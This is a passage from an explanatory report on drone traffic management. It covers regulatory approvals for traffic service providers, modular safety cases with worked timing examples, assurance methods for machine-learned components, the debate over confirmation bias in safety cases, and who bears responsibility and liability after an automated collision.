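| One supplier's software | Every provider that uses the same code, even if the companies compete |

F3548 assumes that operators stay connected and allows only limited gaps in connection. Running several synchronised copies of the shared index reduces the risk of losing it. This helps if a server breaks but not if the software is faulty. The standard stops a new flight from starting if its provider is down, which is safe for a drone on the ground but does nothing for one already in the air.

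Even without a shared cause of failure, multiplying two average miss rates can underestimate how many conflicts both layers miss. Many of the conflicts that reach detect and avoid involve a drone that has left its plan, perhaps in strong wind or with a failing sensor, so they are harder than average. If the system misses 30% of these cases instead of 10%, the two layers together miss 3% of conflicts instead of 1%. A risk ratio from ordinary simulated encounters would not show this higher miss rate.

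### What each regulator approves

The approvals concentrate on companies and services. No approval covers all the layers over a particular suburb.

| | US practice in 2026 | Proposed US rule, Part 146 | EU Regulation 2021/664 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Signs an agreement with the FAA but gets no certificate | Needs a certificate | Needs a certificate |
| Service | The FAA accepts it for use under particular waivers or exemptions | Needs its own authorisation | The certificate covers the services |
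| Software | Part of the service evaluation | Must support services that meet industry standards | Part of the evidence for the certificate |
| Airspace | No special designation | No special designation | The member state designates it after a risk assessment |

In current US practice, a provider must show the FAA a working service, a hazard analysis and a process for controlling software versions. Providers of strategic deconfliction must also submit a report from an accepted set of automated tests. The FAA does not expect detailed test results, and it accepts a declaration for many other items. In its checklist, it also asks how providers test unreleased software with each other, which partly addresses the problem with separate updates. But a fault that the common tests do not cover could be present in every approved service.

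Part 146 would certify providers directly instead of accepting them through an operator's waiver or exemption. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* compares this legal category to that of flight schools. Each service would be authorised separately, which Smith welcomes because it holds providers accountable at more than one level. A company good at sharing flight plans would not automatically be allowed to supply live monitoring, for example. An operator could also be its own provider, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Providers would keep records of software revisions, and operators would report service failures.

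Ryan reports that Part 146 is part of the same package as the proposed BVLOS rules, which reached the White House for review on 10 July 2026 and have a legal deadline of 7 December.

Under the EU regulation, every drone operator in designated U-space must use four services: network identification, which shares the drone's identity and position; geo-awareness, which supplies airspace restrictions; flight authorisation, which checks plans for conflicts; and traffic information, which warns about nearby aircraft. Live conformance monitoring is compulsory only if the member state requires it. Where U-space has no air traffic control, crewed aircraft must make their positions electronically visible, which addresses a gap in F3548.

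The designation gives a European authority a reason to examine a whole area, including its terrain, crewed traffic and obstacles. That review would be a good time to check which services depend on the same mobile network or supplier. US operators can start sooner because they do not have to wait for a designation, but the US approach relies more on each operator to find out how its suppliers' services could fail together.

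### Learned functions inside the services

Strategic deconfliction does not need machine learning, because ordinary code can calculate whether two blocks overlap. Flytrex describes its Dallas system as automatic, but as with Amazon's route planning, that does not show that any of it uses machine learning.

Published work on learned conflict resolution is still mainly done in simulation. The Frisco and air-taxi studies described earlier both covered in-flight decisions, which F3548 excludes. Traffic services may use machine learning for forecasts sooner than for conflict resolution. Commercial UAV News lists weather information and hazard alerts among the services that Part 146 would regulate, and a provider could use machine learning for either.

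The risk of using a learned function depends on what its output feeds into. If a learned planner proposes routes and a simple program checks each one for overlaps, a bad proposal wastes time, but the program rejects it, much as in runtime assurance. The risk is greater if a learned function predicts how far wind will push a drone and sets the width of its block accordingly. If it makes the blocks too narrow, the program will correctly find no overlap between them, even though the drones may drift outside them. Aggregate monitoring could reveal the mistake, but only after the flights, possibly days later.

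Few existing rules would require a provider to find that mistake earlier. DO-178C applies to software on aircraft, and its ground counterpart, DO-278A, covers air traffic systems. The FAA asks a drone traffic provider for design assurance evidence only if its service follows such a standard. The joint standard for machine learning would cover air traffic management once published. EASA's proposed AI specifications do not yet set out what a U-space provider would have to do.

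Existing approvals could still require useful evidence. In its checklist, the FAA asks providers how they chose the values behind each block and how reliable the blocks are for the drone concerned. For the wind predictor, a provider could answer with the share of flight time that drones spent inside their blocks, broken down by wind speed and location. An overall figure of 95% could hide a much lower figure on windy days, when neighbouring drones are most likely to stray from their plans at the same time.

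## Safety cases that depend on several companies

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. For drones in shared airspace, much of that evidence may belong to companies other than the one making the argument. For example, a drone traffic service might show that its customers' drones stay inside their planned blocks of airspace for 95% of their flight time. To judge whether a flight is safe, somebody still has to work out what could happen during the other 5% and combine the answer with evidence about the drone, the map and the supervisor.

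### What a safety case contains

The main claim of a safety case might be "the drone keeps clear of helicopters on its way home". The argument divides this into smaller claims until evidence, such as test results, analyses or training records, can support each one directly. The context defines the claim's terms, including which drone, software version and suburb it covers. An assumption is a statement that the argument uses without proving, such as that local helicopters broadcast their positions. Engineers often draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation.

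A compliance checklist records whether the required items exist, but not why they are enough. Rushby suggests that a committee writing a standard in effect builds a generic safety case for a whole class of systems, but generally doesn't write down the argument. A team that completes the 71 objectives for level A software therefore has plenty of evidence but no written argument that it is sufficient. A risk assessment estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, and a safety case uses those estimates to argue that the protective measures work and will keep working.

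*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the development of safety cases to British disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Civil aviation has relied more on standards. NASA researchers have recommended safety cases (under the broader name "assurance cases") for increasingly autonomous systems. But according to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), EASA's machine learning guidance did not explicitly mention them at the time.

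### How SORA divides up the evidence

Europe's method for approving medium-risk drone flights, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), comes close to a safety case. The operator first works out a ground risk class, a number that rises with the drone's size, its speed and the number of people below, then lowers it for measures such as a parachute. The air risk class runs from *a*, where the drone is very unlikely to meet a crewed aircraft, to *d*. The two classes together determine a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) from I to VI. The table comes from DroneTalks' *Step 7 of the SORA methodology*, which reproduces an older version of SORA.

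| Air risk class | Ground risk 3 | Ground risk 4 | Ground risk 5 | Ground risk 6 | Ground risk 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* or *b* | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| *c* | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| *d* | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

If a parachute reduces the ground risk class from 5 to 3, the SAIL falls from IV to II in air risk class *b*. In class *c* it stays at IV, because the parachute doesn't reduce the risk of colliding with a helicopter.

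Operations at a higher SAIL must have a lower rate of loss of control. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) links each level's maximum rate to controls on operations, organisation, staff, design and production. JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) recommends safety objectives for each level. For each objective, integrity is how much safety the measure provides, and assurance is how well the operator can prove this. In the older table, the objective that a competent company made the drone is optional at SAIL II but must be met with medium robustness at SAIL IV. The same drone could therefore need evidence from its manufacturer over one town but not over another.

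The objectives below come from the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *CAP 3017* (2024), and the second column shows who would usually hold the evidence.

| Objective | Likely source of evidence |
|---|---|
| A competent company made the drone | Manufacturer |
| The design is safe and reliable | Manufacturer |
| The command link is good enough | Manufacturer and mobile network |
| A competent company maintains the drone | Operator or maintenance contractor |
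| External services are adequate for the flight | Traffic, map and weather suppliers |
| Crew are trained and procedures tested | Operator |

The outside evidence becomes more important as the risk rises. In a reply to comments on its rules, EASA notes that at SAIL V and VI the drone's design and the external systems contribute more to loss of control. EASA (2023) explains that the competent authority, or a body it chooses, can assess the evidence.

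Transportstyrelsen's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA)* (2020), the Swedish transport agency's copy of an earlier text, warns operators not to use SORA as a checklist. Operators may be tempted to do so because SORA's designers have already decided which objectives are enough for each SAIL, so an operator can meet them one by one without arguing that they work together.

### Two promises and one flight home

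In a modular safety case, each company argues that its own part is safe and states which results others may rely on. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) explains that researchers developed this approach to cope with change and with the size of modern systems, but that its wider adoption remains an open question.

An assume-guarantee contract links two modules. In it, one party guarantees a property provided that another meets a condition, and somebody must show that every condition holds. Contracts of this kind covered the two delivery drones that collided because both climbed, but nobody had checked the conditions.

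Suppose the drone and helicopter from the earlier head-on example meet at 350 feet as the drone flies home at 73 miles an hour, and the gap between them closes at about 276 feet per second. Suppose also that the drone has cameras but no ADS-B receiver, so a traffic service tells it about helicopters that broadcast their positions.

| Company | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The cameras detect a helicopter at 4,000 feet; the drone starts to descend within 5 seconds, at 15 feet per second | Daylight, clear air, closing speed of at most 276 feet per second, stated software version |
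| Service provider | A warning about any helicopter within 9,000 feet reaches the drone within 5 seconds | The helicopter broadcasts; the drone is connected and reports its position |

The operator claims that the cameras alone prevent a near collision, which requires the drone to be 100 feet lower by the time the helicopter is 500 feet away. It also claims that the drone stays well clear with the service's warning, which requires it to be 250 feet lower by the time the helicopter is 2,000 feet away. The drone takes 2 seconds to act on a warning after receiving it.

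For the well-clear claim, the helicopter covers the 7,000 feet between the two distances in 25.4 seconds. The drone needs 5 seconds for the message, 2 to react and 16.7 to descend, a total of 23.7 seconds.

| Claim | Time available | Time needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No near collision, cameras only | 12.7 s | 11.7 s | 1.0 s |
| Well clear, message takes 5 s | 25.4 s | 23.7 s | 1.7 s |
| Well clear, message takes 10 s | 25.4 s | 28.7 s | −3.3 s |
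| No near collision, message takes 10 s | 30.8 s | 18.7 s | 12.1 s |

If the delay doubles, the well-clear claim fails because the drone has descended only about 200 feet when the helicopter is 2,000 feet away. The near-collision claim still holds, because the cameras do not use the message and even a late warning leaves enough time to descend 100 feet.

The calculation also shows that the well-clear claim holds for any delay up to 6.7 seconds. A provider that slowed from 5 seconds to 6 would therefore break its promise, but the operator's argument would still hold. If the delay stayed at 10 seconds, the operator could restore the claim by limiting the drone to about 51 miles an hour.

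Some conditions remain unresolved. The provider's guarantee does not cover a helicopter that does not broadcast, so only the cameras protect against it. Descending 250 feet takes the drone to 100 feet above the ground, which is safe only if nothing below is taller than that. After Tolleson, an operator should find out who checks for cranes and how often.

A real contract would also need to state how often the provider must meet its limit. If it did so in 95% of cases, 5% of these head-on encounters could still end in a loss of well clear. If every message took 10 seconds, all of these encounters would end that way, while ASTM's avoidance standard allows at most 40%. Slower and more oblique encounters would lower the overall figure, so the operator would have to simulate its real mixture of traffic.

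### York's methods for learned parts and whole systems

The 4,000-foot promise depends on a learned detector. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), sets out a six-stage method for arguing that such a component is safe. The first stage takes the safety requirement from the wider system, the second translates it into requirements for the model, and the other four cover data, training, verification and deployment. Much of the evidence would be the same as for learning assurance, but each stage ends with a written argument that states its assumptions and uncertainties.

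The translation stage shows why the argument is useful. The requirement "detect a helicopter at 4,000 feet" is too vague to test a neural network against. With the camera assumed earlier for the wire detector, a helicopter's 8-foot-wide front covers about four pixels at that distance. The model's requirement therefore has to state how often the model must find a four-pixel object, over how many frames and against which backgrounds.

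AMLAS deliberately assumes that the requirement given to the component is correct, and Hawkins and colleagues expect the safety case for the whole system to prove it. This is in effect an assume-guarantee contract. If 4,000 feet is too short because the operator now flies faster, the drone can be unsafe even though the argument about the detector is sound.

York's method for the whole system is SACE (safety assurance of autonomous systems in complex environments). *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes its eight phases. The developer defines where the system will operate, identifies hazardous scenarios, and sets out how the system will stay safe in them. The developer then sets requirements and designs the system, using AMLAS for the learned parts. The remaining phases cover failures, operation outside the intended conditions, and verification. The phase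 on outside conditions suits delivery drones because a drone caught by fog halfway home cannot just stop flying.

Published trials show that teams can build safety cases with AMLAS, but the trials do not measure whether the resulting systems are safer. McDermid and colleagues describe its use for wildfire detection from a satellite, emergency braking in a car and treatment advice for sepsis, none of which involves a drone. The braking trial is the most informative about usability because none of the method's developers took part. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which describes that trial, states that the AMLAS process yields 34 pieces of safety evidence.

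SACE has had less use. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts its principles to trains, but only at the concept stage, so it does not test them in service. McDermid and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach does not specify precisely how much evidence is enough. Two companies could follow it and promise the same detection range based on very different amounts of testing.

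### Generating a case for each drone

Writing a safety case by hand takes time and expertise that a hobbyist or small operator may not have. Hunter, Gohar and colleagues (2025), in *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces*, propose a method called SafeSPLE that automatically generates one for each small drone's request to enter managed airspace.

The method starts with a hazard analysis and a model of the features that vary between flights, such as the pilot, vehicle, mission, airspace and weather. The example has 51 features, which combine into 288,202 valid variants. Engineers then write one general safety case with blanks. When a pilot applies, software fills in the blanks from the application, weather services and the manufacturer's published specifications. The generated case shows any claim that the evidence does not support.

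Hunter and colleagues worked through two small cases. The simpler one checks only that the pilot has a certificate and enough flight hours. The other, for pilots without that evidence, compares the weather and battery with the drone's limits.

| | DJI Mini 4 Pro | DEERC D20 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate price | $1,000 | $50 |
| Wind gusts on the day | 6 m/s | 8 m/s |
| Wind limit | 10 m/s (published) | 3 m/s (assumed) |
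| Planned flight / battery life | 16 / 34 minutes | 5 / 10 minutes |
| Result | Passes | Fails on wind |

In its manual, DEERC tells users not to fly in wind but gives no maximum wind speed, so the researchers chose 3 m/s. This limit is cautious, but when one company omits a figure, another party has to use its own judgement. The DJI result also depends on the manufacturer's figures, and batteries often run out sooner in gusty weather than in a manufacturer's tests.

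The study is an illustration that included no flights and no comparison with experts' decisions, and the researchers were still building the tool. They leave open whether a failed case should block entry or serve as advice to a certified pilot, though they think current US rules lean towards advice. For a busy suburb, the larger gap is that the worked examples treat each flight separately. A hundred drones could each pass on wind and battery without any of the cases covering how they would affect one another.

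### When one company updates its model

Suppose the manufacturer retrains its detector to find cables better. The new version does, but its detection range for helicopters drops from 4,000 feet to 3,600. The detector's average accuracy may have improved, but the operator's near-collision claim now fails because the drone has 11.2 seconds and needs 11.7. The traffic provider's promise and the well-clear claim still hold. Another company that had tested its own drone with the old version would have to check whether its results still applied.

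A change notice can prevent this only if it contains the figures that others rely on. An operator could act on "helicopter detection range reduced to 3,600 feet in daylight" before installing the update, but not on "improved obstacle perception". The notice should also state the conditions in which the figures apply, because a new version that needs more light could have the same stated range but achieve it for fewer hours of the day.

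The operator then carries out an impact analysis, following each changed figure to the claims that use it. Here it would find one broken claim and could restore it by limiting the drone to about 66 miles an hour. The analysis is quick if the contracts are written down. If the operator's safety case only cites "the manufacturer's test report", somebody has to reread the whole argument.

Some changes come without notice, because the helicopters, weather and flying habits a system encounters can gradually come to differ from those in its training data. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) proposes monitoring for such drift and overseeing retraining throughout a system's life. However, it is a conceptual framework, and it says that guidance for systems in service remains vague. Topcu and colleagues also want assurance arguments to adapt as conditions change, in a way that everyone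 affected can see.

Monitoring is slow when events are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the cameras detect fewer than 10% of helicopters too late, an operator needs about 30 encounters with no late detection. A fleet flying 1,500 hours a day, with one encounter every 1,000 hours, would collect them in 20 days. With one encounter every 100,000 hours, it would take about five and a half years, and the manufacturer would probably have replaced the model many times by then.

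Companies could pool data from their encounters, although the detection ranges of one firm's cameras are a poor guide to those of another's. Reports of new hazards are more useful to other companies. Hawkins gives a medical example in which experience with earlier insulin pumps reveals that patients can be allergic to the materials, a hazard missing from the new pump's list. Likewise, a report that a drone clipped a garden cable in Texas while climbing after a delivery could prompt every operator to check whether its own safety case covers that climb.

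### Confirmation bias and the evidence for safety cases

All of this assumes that the people writing the argument want to find its faults. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, doubts that the format encourages them to. Her 2011 paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. A writer who starts from that conclusion tends to collect support for it and overlook evidence against it. According to Hawkins, Leveson also complains that companies write the case after the design is finished, too late to influence it, and that it turns into a paperwork exercise.

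The usual example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. The official review called the aircraft's safety case "riddled with errors" and found that it had missed the key dangers, but concluded that a properly prepared one would have prevented the loss. The accident can therefore be used to support both the argument by Leveson's side that the method fails and its defenders' argument that it matters.

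Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce. Peter Ladkin objected on a safety mailing list (*NYTimes* (2014)) that, if the bias were so serious, the reviewers who certify civil aircraft should suffer badly from it too. This is a fair objection, but a reviewer who checks work against a fixed list of objectives is less easily persuaded by a good story.

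The fullest reply to Leveson is *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* by Peter Wilkinson, a consultant who worked on Britain's offshore safety case rules after Piper Alpha and so has a stake in them. He finds no support for Leveson's statement that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. He argues that the remedy for bias is a regulator with the skill and standing to challenge what companies submit, and that prescriptive rules have the same problem because they also amount to a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe.

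Wilkinson cites a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the offshore rules improved how hazards were identified and controlled. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Opinions on safety culture were mixed, and some firms doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review covered perceived benefits, so it is weak evidence about accidents.

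Habli and colleagues work at York, where much of the method originated, and still conclude that "empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak". They consider the bias objection credible. They also note that researchers have not shown that most other safety activities are worth their cost, partly because major accidents are too rare to allow comparisons. Expressing confidence in a safety case as a percentage does not solve this problem. A NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found little evidence that any proposed way of calculating that confidence would give trustworthy results in practice.

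Hawkins proposes that developers challenge their own argument as they write it. At each level, they look for ways a claim, its context or its evidence could be wrong. They then rebut the challenge, change the system or the argument, add evidence to increase confidence, or set requirements for operation and monitoring. Independent reviewers examine the result. This seems a sensible response to the complaint about late paperwork, but Hawkins illustrates it only with the simplified insulin pump, and developers may not think of the challenges that would expose hazards they have overlooked.

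When a safety case depends on several companies, the bias can go unnoticed in another way. The provider wants to sell a 5-second warning and the operator wants to believe in it, so neither has much reason to ask whether the provider measured the delay on a quiet day. A reviewer could ask for figures from the busiest hour. In Jessen's simulation of a sudden airspace closure, some checks between flight plans took nearly 30 seconds. Those checks were not helicopter warnings, but a warning delayed that long would arrive too late to prevent even a near collision, since the limit is 22 seconds. The drone would then depend on its cameras, with a margin of one second.

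## Who is responsible when an automated flight goes wrong

A contract between companies can record who promised what, but when a promise is broken and someone gets hurt, people also want to know who is responsible. The answer is easy to find when one person flies one drone. In 2017 a hobby drone hit an Army helicopter near New York. Its pilot was 2.5 miles away, had deliberately flown it out of sight, and knew that helicopters often used the area, according to Plane & Pilot's *NTSB Issues Final Report On Black Hawk/Drone Collision*. The pilot had a duty to keep clear of the helicopter, made the choices that caused the collision, and could be penalised by law, and most people would think the pilot deserved the blame.

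There are four kinds of responsibility for an accident. Role duty is what people must do because of the position they hold. Causal contribution is the difference their acts or omissions made to whether the accident happened. Legal liability means that a court or regulator can make them pay or penalise them. Moral blame is deserved criticism, which normally depends on what they knew and could have done. On an automated delivery flight, different people can bear each kind.

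### One collision, four answers

In the head-on encounter from the safety-case example, the manufacturer promised detection at 4,000 feet, and the traffic service provider promised a warning within 5 seconds of a helicopter coming within 9,000 feet. On this invented flight, the learned detector misses the helicopter, which is dark against a wooded hillside. The provider's warning takes 30 seconds. The operating company's supervisor is watching 20 drones and has turned to one with a low battery. The drone and helicopter collide, and the helicopter pilot breaks a leg in a forced landing.

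The drone and the helicopter close the 9,000 feet between them in 32.6 seconds, so the warning arrives 2.6 seconds before the collision. A warning after 5 seconds would have left enough time to descend, and so would a detection at 4,000 feet. The collision therefore happened only because both safeguards failed. Each company can truthfully say that the collision would not have happened if the other had kept its promise, but that excuses neither of them. The supervisor's inattention made no difference, because even someone watching the right drone would have learned of the helicopter with only 2.6 seconds left.

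| | Role duty | Causal contribution | Legal liability | Moral blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Supply a detector that performs as promised | Yes | Likely, if a court finds the detector defective | Only if it knew, or should have known, about dark backgrounds |
| Service provider | Deliver warnings on time | Yes | Depends on its contract and whether it was careless | Serious if it knew its service slowed at busy times |
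| Supervisor | Watch the drones and step in | None | Possible, but the employer usually pays | Little |
| Operating company | Choose suppliers, set workloads, keep flights safe | Yes, through its choice of suppliers and safeguards | Likely | Depends on what it checked and which warnings it ignored |

Blame depends almost entirely on what happened before the flight. If the manufacturer's own tests showed that the detector missed helicopters against dark trees, and the manufacturer sold it anyway, the manufacturer deserves blame. If it tested the detector in thousands of encounters, including some against hillsides, and found no weakness, it may owe the helicopter pilot compensation without having done anything wrong.

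### How many drones one person can supervise

The supervisor could have mattered in a slightly different accident. Suppose the warning arrives 5 seconds after the helicopter comes within 9,000 feet, but a software fault makes the drone ignore it, so only the supervisor can act. The supervisor looks at each of the 20 drones for three seconds, so a full round takes 60 seconds. As in the earlier examples, a person needs ten seconds to notice, understand and respond, and the drone needs 6.7 seconds to descend 100 feet. The drone must finish descending by 30.8 seconds, so the supervisor has to look at it between 5 and 14.1 seconds, a window of 9.1 seconds.

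A supervisor on a 60-second round reaches that drone inside the window about 15% of the time. With four drones and a 12-second round, the figure is about 76%. The supervisor would always reach it in time only with three or fewer drones. These figures are invented, and a company could improve on them with an alarm that directs the supervisor to the right drone. But the alarm relies on software and a data feed, which are among the things the supervisor is there to check, and two alarms at once would bring back part of the problem.

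US rules for small drones, known as Part 107, let a pilot fly only one drone at a time unless the FAA waives the limit. Light-show companies depend on these waivers. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) lets Sky Elements, a Texas company, fly several drones at once and names one "responsible person".

### What the proposed US rule would require

Under Part 107, responsibility falls on the individual pilot even when the pilot works for a company, which is why waivers carry a person's name, according to the trade news site DroneLife. The FAA's proposed rule for BVLOS flights, Part 108, would instead give the operating company primary responsibility for safety and compliance. *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, calls this a "corporate responsibility model". The company would have to train its staff, check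 that they are fit for duty, keep records and protect its systems from cyberattack. Lower-risk operations would need a permit. Others would need a certificate, which involves a formal safety management system, an FAA-accepted training programme, validation tests and closer oversight.

According to Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA's BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance*, each operation would have an operations supervisor responsible for flight safety and compliance and, where needed, flight coordinators who monitor flights and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's licence from the FAA, so after an accident the agency would have no licence to suspend and would have to act mainly against the company's permit or certificate. That fits the arithmetic above, since the company decides how many drones each coordinator watches.

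The manufacturer would have to test its aircraft and set the aircraft's operating limitations before declaring that it meets published industry standards, according to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*. In the invented collision, the manufacturer would be responsible for a declaration that overstated the detector's range. If the company had flown the drone at dusk despite a daylight-only limitation, it would bear more of the responsibility.

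Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* describes a proposal under which manufacturers and traffic service providers would have to keep compliance and software records. Operators would report service failures, losses of control and damage above $500. After the collision, these records should show which software version the drone was running and probably how late the warning was. Without them, the helicopter pilot would find it very hard to show what either company did wrong.

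Part 108 would set duties, but an injured person would still usually sue under state law. A negligence claim requires proof that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and caused the harm. A product claim generally requires proof that a defect caused the harm. In many states a breach of a safety regulation counts as evidence of negligence, so the new duties would affect these lawsuits too. The NTSB investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in civil claims for damages.

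The final rule could differ from all of this, and according to Ryan it was still under review on 3 December 2026. The FAA has already missed one deadline set by Congress, publishing the proposal in August 2025, eleven months late.

### Who has to give way

Drones now have to give way to crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, a Part 108 drone would have right of way over a crewed aircraft unless one of four exceptions applied, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the subject for comment:

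1. The crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative.
2. It is in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busier airports.
3. It is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport.
4. It is over the most densely populated category of area.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed this change. AOPA, which represents aircraft owners and pilots, objected with a coalition that included firefighting, agricultural and air ambulance pilots, balloonists and parachutists. These groups expect the change to affect them most. It departs from existing rules that give priority to less manoeuvrable aircraft, such as balloons, which cannot steer out of a drone's way. The agricultural aviators' association NAAA wrote in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude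 crewed aircraft".

Drone businesses mostly welcomed the proposal as a whole. AUVSI, the drone industry's association, complains in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that a patchwork of waivers and exemptions has held back growth. NBAA, the business aviation association, also expects a more consistent framework, according to its *Long-Awaited Proposed BVLOS Drone Rule Published* (2025). Diana Furchtgott-Roth, in a comment for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defends the proposal's "strong safety margins and notable redundancy".

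The industry is less united on right of way. At two listening sessions in January 2026, the FAA heard general support from drone makers and trade associations for requiring crewed aircraft to carry ADS-B or a similar device. Some attendees preferred to require detect-and-avoid systems on drones, and others doubted that ADS-B works well enough at low altitude. In written comments, some people called the proposed detect-and-avoid requirement prohibitively expensive, while a smaller group thought drone companies should bear more of the cost of joining the airspace.

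The pilots have the stronger safety argument. Outside busy airspace and the densest areas, the proposal would rely on the pilot of an aircraft that does not broadcast its position to see the drone and yield to it. The Experimental Aircraft Association points out in General Aviation News (2025) that this pilot would get no ADS-B signal from the drone. The pilot would have to spot a small drone by eye, which the small-drone avoidance standards assume pilots cannot do. Part 108 drones would carry lights, which might help, but the pilot would still often be unable to carry out the duty to yield.

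Such a rule would still affect who pays after an accident. Suppose a jury values a helicopter pilot's injuries at $1 million and puts 30% of the fault on the pilot for failing to yield. The pilot would receive $700,000 in most states, but nothing in the few states where any fault by the injured person bars a claim.

A cheap, reliable beacon would make the proposal much easier to defend, because pilots could meet their duty by switching it on. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but decided against it because of the cost. In its January notice it asked whether any alternative devices were available, how soon manufacturers could supply them and whether they should warn the pilot of a fault. GAO's audit found that no company was then making such a beacon. A fault warning matters because, if a beacon failed silently, the helicopter would lose its right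 of way without either side knowing.

### Duties and product liability in Europe

European Regulation 2019/947 puts the main duties on the drone operator, which must write procedures, ensure that staff are competent and designate a remote pilot. The pilot must avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft and end a flight that becomes dangerous. On an automatic flight, the regulation defines the remote pilot as someone who monitors the drone's course and remains able to intervene at any time. A supervisor who reaches the right drone in time on 15% of occasions meets that definition formally but not in practice. In autonomous operations, which roughly correspond to EASA's AI level 3, the pilot cannot intervene, and the operator must allocate all the pilot's tasks in its procedures.

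Under Regulation 2021/664, a U-space provider must use systems that guarantee the quality and latency of its services, keep operational records for at least 30 days and have arrangements to cover its liabilities. An operator that receives traffic information must act on it to avoid a collision. The provider would therefore be in breach if it sent a warning late, and the operator would be in breach if it ignored a warning sent on time.

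Neither regulation decides who compensates the helicopter pilot. National law covers much of this question, and some countries make it easy to sue the operator. Germany, for example, holds the keeper of an aircraft liable, without proof of fault, for harm it does to third parties. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, adds a claim against manufacturers. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. The directive expressly treats software as a product, whereas lawyers disputed whether software on its own counted under its 1985 predecessor.

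| Whom the helicopter pilot could sue | Basis | What the pilot must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Drone manufacturer | Product Liability Directive | Defect, damage and a causal link, but no fault |
| Supplier of the detector | Same, as maker of a defective component | The same, for the component |
| Traffic service provider | Same, if its data feed counts as part of the drone; otherwise national law | As above, or usually carelessness |
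| Operating company | National law | Harm caused by the flight in Germany; elsewhere, often carelessness |
| Supervisor | National law | Carelessness that caused the harm |

The traffic provider's liability under the directive depends on how the drone uses its data. The directive treats a digital service as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without the service, and the manufacturer supplies the service or consents to its integration. Its preamble gives the example of traffic data supplied to a navigation system. A drone designed around one provider's warnings would probably fit this description. If the operator had chosen the provider without the manufacturer's involvement, the pilot might have to rely on national law.

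The pilot would find it nearly impossible to prove a defect in a neural network if that required explaining the network's weights. The directive therefore lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible. A court must presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, it can be enough to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut each presumption. In the invented collision, test records showing many missed helicopters against dark trees would be strong evidence of a defect.

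The directive covers injuries to people and damage to private property, but not damage to property used only for business. The pilot could claim for the broken leg, but the owner of a commercial helicopter would need another legal route to claim for damage to it. A drone that entered service before the cut-off stays under the older law unless somebody modifies it substantially. According to the preamble, a software update can be such a modification, so a retrained detector could bring an old drone under the new rules. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove.

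Manufacturers can still escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. A manufacturer could try to argue that nobody could have found a weakness in a neural network's weights. This would be difficult if more test flights over wooded hills would have exposed the weakness.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

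The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a similar argument about unpredictable machines in a 2004 paper, *The responsibility gap*, and applied it to both moral responsibility and liability. In outline:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had enough control to change it.
2. A learning machine acts on rules that it acquires from data or experience, not on rules that its makers wrote.
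3. Its makers therefore cannot foresee or control what it does in a particular case.
4. Its operators cannot either, since they usually know less about it than the makers do.
5. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
6. For some of the harm that such machines cause, nobody is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

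The first premise does not always hold for legal compensation. A German aircraft keeper, or a manufacturer under the EU directive, can have to pay for harm they did not foresee. The premise is much more plausible for moral blame.

The step from the second premise to the third is weaker. The manufacturer cannot predict which helicopter its detector will miss, but it can estimate how often the detector will miss one. A drug company cannot predict which patient will have a bad reaction either, but people still hold it responsible for selling a drug whose known risks are too high. Matthias was also concerned with machines that keep learning in use. Aviation regulators have started with models frozen before use, so manufacturers can test the same version that flies.

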